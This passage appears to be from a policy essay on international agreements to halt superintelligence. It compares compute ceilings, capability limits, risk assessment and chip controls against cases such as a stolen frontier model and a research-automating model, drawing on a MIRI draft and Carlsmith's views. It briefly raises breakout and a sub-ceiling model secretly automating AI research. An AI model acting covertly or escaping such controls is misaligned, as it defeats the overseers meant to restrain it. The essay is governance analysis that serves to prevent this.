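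### Choosing what to forbid

This table applies the four cases to each proposal taken alone, with a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

| What the agreement limits | Harmless medical model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Model that automates AI research, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Stolen copy of a frontier model | Idle chips kept for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forbidden | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed until training starts |
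| Superintelligence by name | Allowed | Allowed unless it is superintelligent | Not covered | Allowed |
| Capability | Allowed | Forbidden, if tests reveal the ability | Covered only if possession is banned | Allowed |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Allowed within the share | Allowed within the share | Not covered | Allowed |
| Models used for AI research | Allowed | No use in AI research for nine months | Usable for AI research once old enough | Allowed |
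| Level of risk | Allowed if assessors agree | Forbidden if assessors see the danger | Thief unlikely to submit to assessment | Assessors could count it as a risk |
| Number of chips | Allowed if enough chips are available | Allowed | Slowed by a shortage of chips | Forbidden above the limit |

A compute ceiling does badly on these cases, even though it is among the easier limits to define and verify. The alternatives that handle the medical model and the research model correctly rely on somebody's judgement of what a model can do or what people use it for. None of the limits on training or research does much about theft or breakout. Dealing with those requires security for existing models and control over chips.

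An agreement could therefore make a ban on superintelligence its stated goal, treat training above a compute ceiling as evidence of a breach, and limit chips and research to protect the ceiling. The MIRI draft does roughly this. The ceiling needs to be low enough that officials have time to notice trouble with the models below it, but it doesn't need to separate every dangerous model from every safe one. If a model below the ceiling could secretly automate AI research, this combination would fail too.

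Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it seems safe. A compute ceiling is well suited to red-lighting, because inspectors only have to check that nobody has exceeded it. To approve a larger model, an international body would have to evaluate its safety, which Carlsmith thinks would be difficult unless rival states shared algorithms and other secrets.

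Negotiators might agree on the halt and leave approvals for later. Carlsmith warns that this could go wrong quickly if some training continued despite the halt or it ended soon, since states would then need a way to decide on the next step before they had designed one. The choice of limit also matters, because a FLOP ceiling is only a number that states can raise and, unlike a limit on risk, doesn't come with a procedure for approving training runs.

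Whoever gives the approvals would also have great power. Under the MIRI draft, a third country that wanted to train a large medical model would need the consent of both the United States and China. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate control over AI in a few hands, especially if it allowed some development to continue. He also worries that careful countries might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian ones.

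Carlsmith still thinks governments should build the means to stop, even before they agree that stopping is necessary. Registering chips and developing ways to verify their use would help enforce almost any of these limits, including ones on research or risk. A government that doubts whether 10^24 FLOP is the right limit could support that work without committing to it.
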